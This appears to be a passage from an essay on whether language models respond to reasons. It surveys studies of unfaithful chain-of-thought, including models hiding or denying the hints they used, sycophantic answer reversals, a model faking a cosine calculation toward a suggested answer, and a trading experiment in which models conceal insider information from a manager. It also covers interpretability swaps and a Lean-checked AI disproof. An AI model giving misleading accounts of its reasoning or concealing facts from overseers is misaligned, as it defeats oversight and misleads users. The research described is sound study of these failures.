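A model can write a good argument for an answer it reached some other way. Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on must be among the causes of the action. Researchers have therefore deliberately introduced a cause of a model's answer and checked whether the model mentions it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their step-by-step explanations defended these answers but hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering, this time slipping hints into the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Later work,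 which Basta and colleagues cite, found that models may deny using a hint even when asked directly.

A model can be persuaded by an influence it doesn't mention. A hint that a professor favours option C is some evidence for C, so a model that relies on it may be responding to a reason without disclosing it. A pattern of As is different because it has no bearing on the question itself, though a shrewd examinee might exploit it. These studies mainly show that a model's written reasoning isn't proof of how it reached its answer.

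Models are better at reporting an influence when it is obvious. Basta and colleagues asked models that had given way to a user whether the user's message had changed their answer. When they had given up a right answer, most models denied the message's influence in 1.4% to 9.0% of cases, but Ministral 14B denied it in 16.4% and Ministral 8B in 30.5%. These figures are rough, because human coders often disagreed about what an explanation meant. A model could also answer correctly by inference, since the user's message is the only thing in the conversation that could have prompted the change.

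A model's answer can even contradict the reasoning it has just written. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a model that had to defend a ban on gutka, a form of chewing tobacco. At the first objection, it considered the health evidence, concluded that the ban was still justified, and then gave the opposite answer. Its written reasons were good, but they evidently didn't determine the answer. This was a single case, in a model that researchers had fine-tuned to reduce sycophancy. Before that training, the model had kept its position through five rounds.

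People also give unreliable accounts of their reasons. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials, or no more than 26% counting those who said later that they had been suspicious. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness. Many of those who missed the swap readily explained the choice, sometimes mentioning features that only the face in their hand had.

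The 13% and 25% figures shouldn't be used to rank people against models, because the first measures how often people notice a switch and the second measures how often a model mentions a hint that influenced it. In both cases, a fluent explanation may follow a choice without describing its cause. People can persuade each other despite choice blindness, so a model's unreliable explanations don't by themselves show that nobody can persuade it.

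Shkolnikov found something similar in two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He told each to choose secretly from ten numbered options and to reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could yet contain a choice that the others lacked. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, and the models made up reasons that fitted whichever option they had just named. But when he put a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, they reported that reason.

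### Changing a concept inside a model

Since a model's own account is poor evidence, researchers have also changed its inner states and observed how its answers changed. In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. Patterns representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with patterns representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The article *J-Space* (2026) lists this kind of hidden multi-step reasoning among that work's main findings, along with planning rhymes in poetry.

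Anthropic also found the same model reasoning backwards. The researchers asked it for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had computed this, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. Tracing the model's inner activity showed that it had started from the suggested answer and worked out which cosine would produce it. The researchers' remark was some evidence that the answer was 4, and it changed what the model said, but the written calculation reversed the order of the model's reasoning.

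In a larger study from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues developed a method for finding inner patterns that dispose a model to say a particular word, either now or later. They measured how small changes in each layer's activity affected the words that followed, then averaged the results over a thousand pieces of text to pick out a general readiness to use a concept, instead of its part in one sentence. They call the space these patterns form the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small part of human thought that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

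In one experiment, a language model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model's internal pattern for "spider" became active, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's activity and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that each required an unstated middle step. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

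Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, to test whether the pattern for "ant" simply contains some of the pattern for "6". Swapping the middle concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. So the model seems to have used the concept before it had computed the answer.

Other trials resemble the spread test but change the model's internal patterns directly. The researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the pattern for "China" and asked for the country's capital, its language and its continent. All three answers should change if the model relies on a shared idea of the country, but they needn't if it stores each answer separately. Over sixteen kinds of question, about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer followed the swap in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the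 swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model therefore uses one representation for several purposes, but not reliably enough to assume that a change will spread everywhere it should.

Some processes were unaffected by the swaps. When a model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it labeled the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, a woman who knows that her office has moved may still drive to the old address.

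Sekatskaya interprets the workspace as a place where something like human deliberation determines the text. The swaps show that a concept inside a model can affect its answer in the way the concept's content predicts, which would not happen with Block's table of stored replies. But the researchers inserted "ant" into the model directly. They showed that a consideration could lead to a conclusion by this route, but they did not test whether a user's argument takes it. Testing this for the travel assistant would require finding the state that the cancellation notice produces, removing it, and checking whether the assistant goes back to recommending the train.

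Ma and colleagues looked inside models while evidence or insistence changed their answers. The parts that drove the two kinds of change overlapped substantially, which may be why training against one so often damaged the other. This overlap weakens the case that models process reasons and pressure separately, at least in models that small. However, any change of answer must involve parts that drop the old answer and produce a new one, so some overlap would occur even if the model had first assessed evidence and insistence quite differently.

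The J-space method is also limited because it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the picture it gives as approximate and incomplete, and they take no position on whether the models experience anything. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the workspace they think underlies conscious access in people, but they also discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests.

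### Whose objective the model pursues

Reasons for acting depend on aims, and a model may get its aim from the prompt. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the same two models, Gemma and Qwen, played a trading system that had traded on inside information, and a manager asked about the trade. Gemma's preference for concealing the information was 33 percentage points stronger when the manager didn't already know, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. A deceiver should take into account what the manager knows. The size of the effect, however, depended heavily on how the question was worded.

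Giving Alpha the objective of maximising returns increased concealment when hiding the truth protected Alpha's gains and also, to a smaller extent, when hiding it would forfeit them. A system that concealed things for profit would have become more honest in the second case, so Alpha may only have been behaving as ruthless traders do in stories. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because other checks suggested that the models hadn't reliably taken in what each choice would cost.

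He concludes that outside signals, such as the role, the objective and the models' training, could account for everything the models did. The experiments therefore give no evidence that a model has an objective of its own. This is an important limit on claims about deceitful AI, but it matters less for persuasion, since Beth could learn from a cancellation notice even though brainwashers had chosen her aims.

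### Following a proof

A long mathematical proof leaves much less room for shortcuts than trivia or trading games do. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of a flat-sided shape, in any number of dimensions, are connected by a path along the edges whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. In November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof produced by an AI, and it passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and the mathematician Gil Kalai discussed it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*.

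Lean is a mechanism of the kind Haugeland described, in which symbols change according to their shapes. It accepts a theorem when given a valid proof, and insistence, flattery and appeals to authority have no effect. By that measure it is better than any person at ignoring irrelevant messages. But the skill is narrow, because Lean can't respond to a cancellation notice or any other reason that isn't a formal proof.

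The AI's part was harder because it had to find the steps. It couldn't have copied the disproof, since nobody had one, and random symbols would almost never form a valid disproof of a well-known conjecture. The AI is therefore a much stronger example of a mechanism following logic than the computing machine Popper used against Haldane.

Finding a valid proof is different from being persuaded by one, because a system might produce many faulty attempts and rely on a checker to discard them, without being able to tell which was sound. A mathematician could test whether a model can follow the argument by showing it two versions of the disproof, one correct and one with a false step in the middle. A model that accepted both would be responding to something other than the proof's validity. A model that accepted only the correct version and could identify the false step in the other would be doing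 what a journal referee does.
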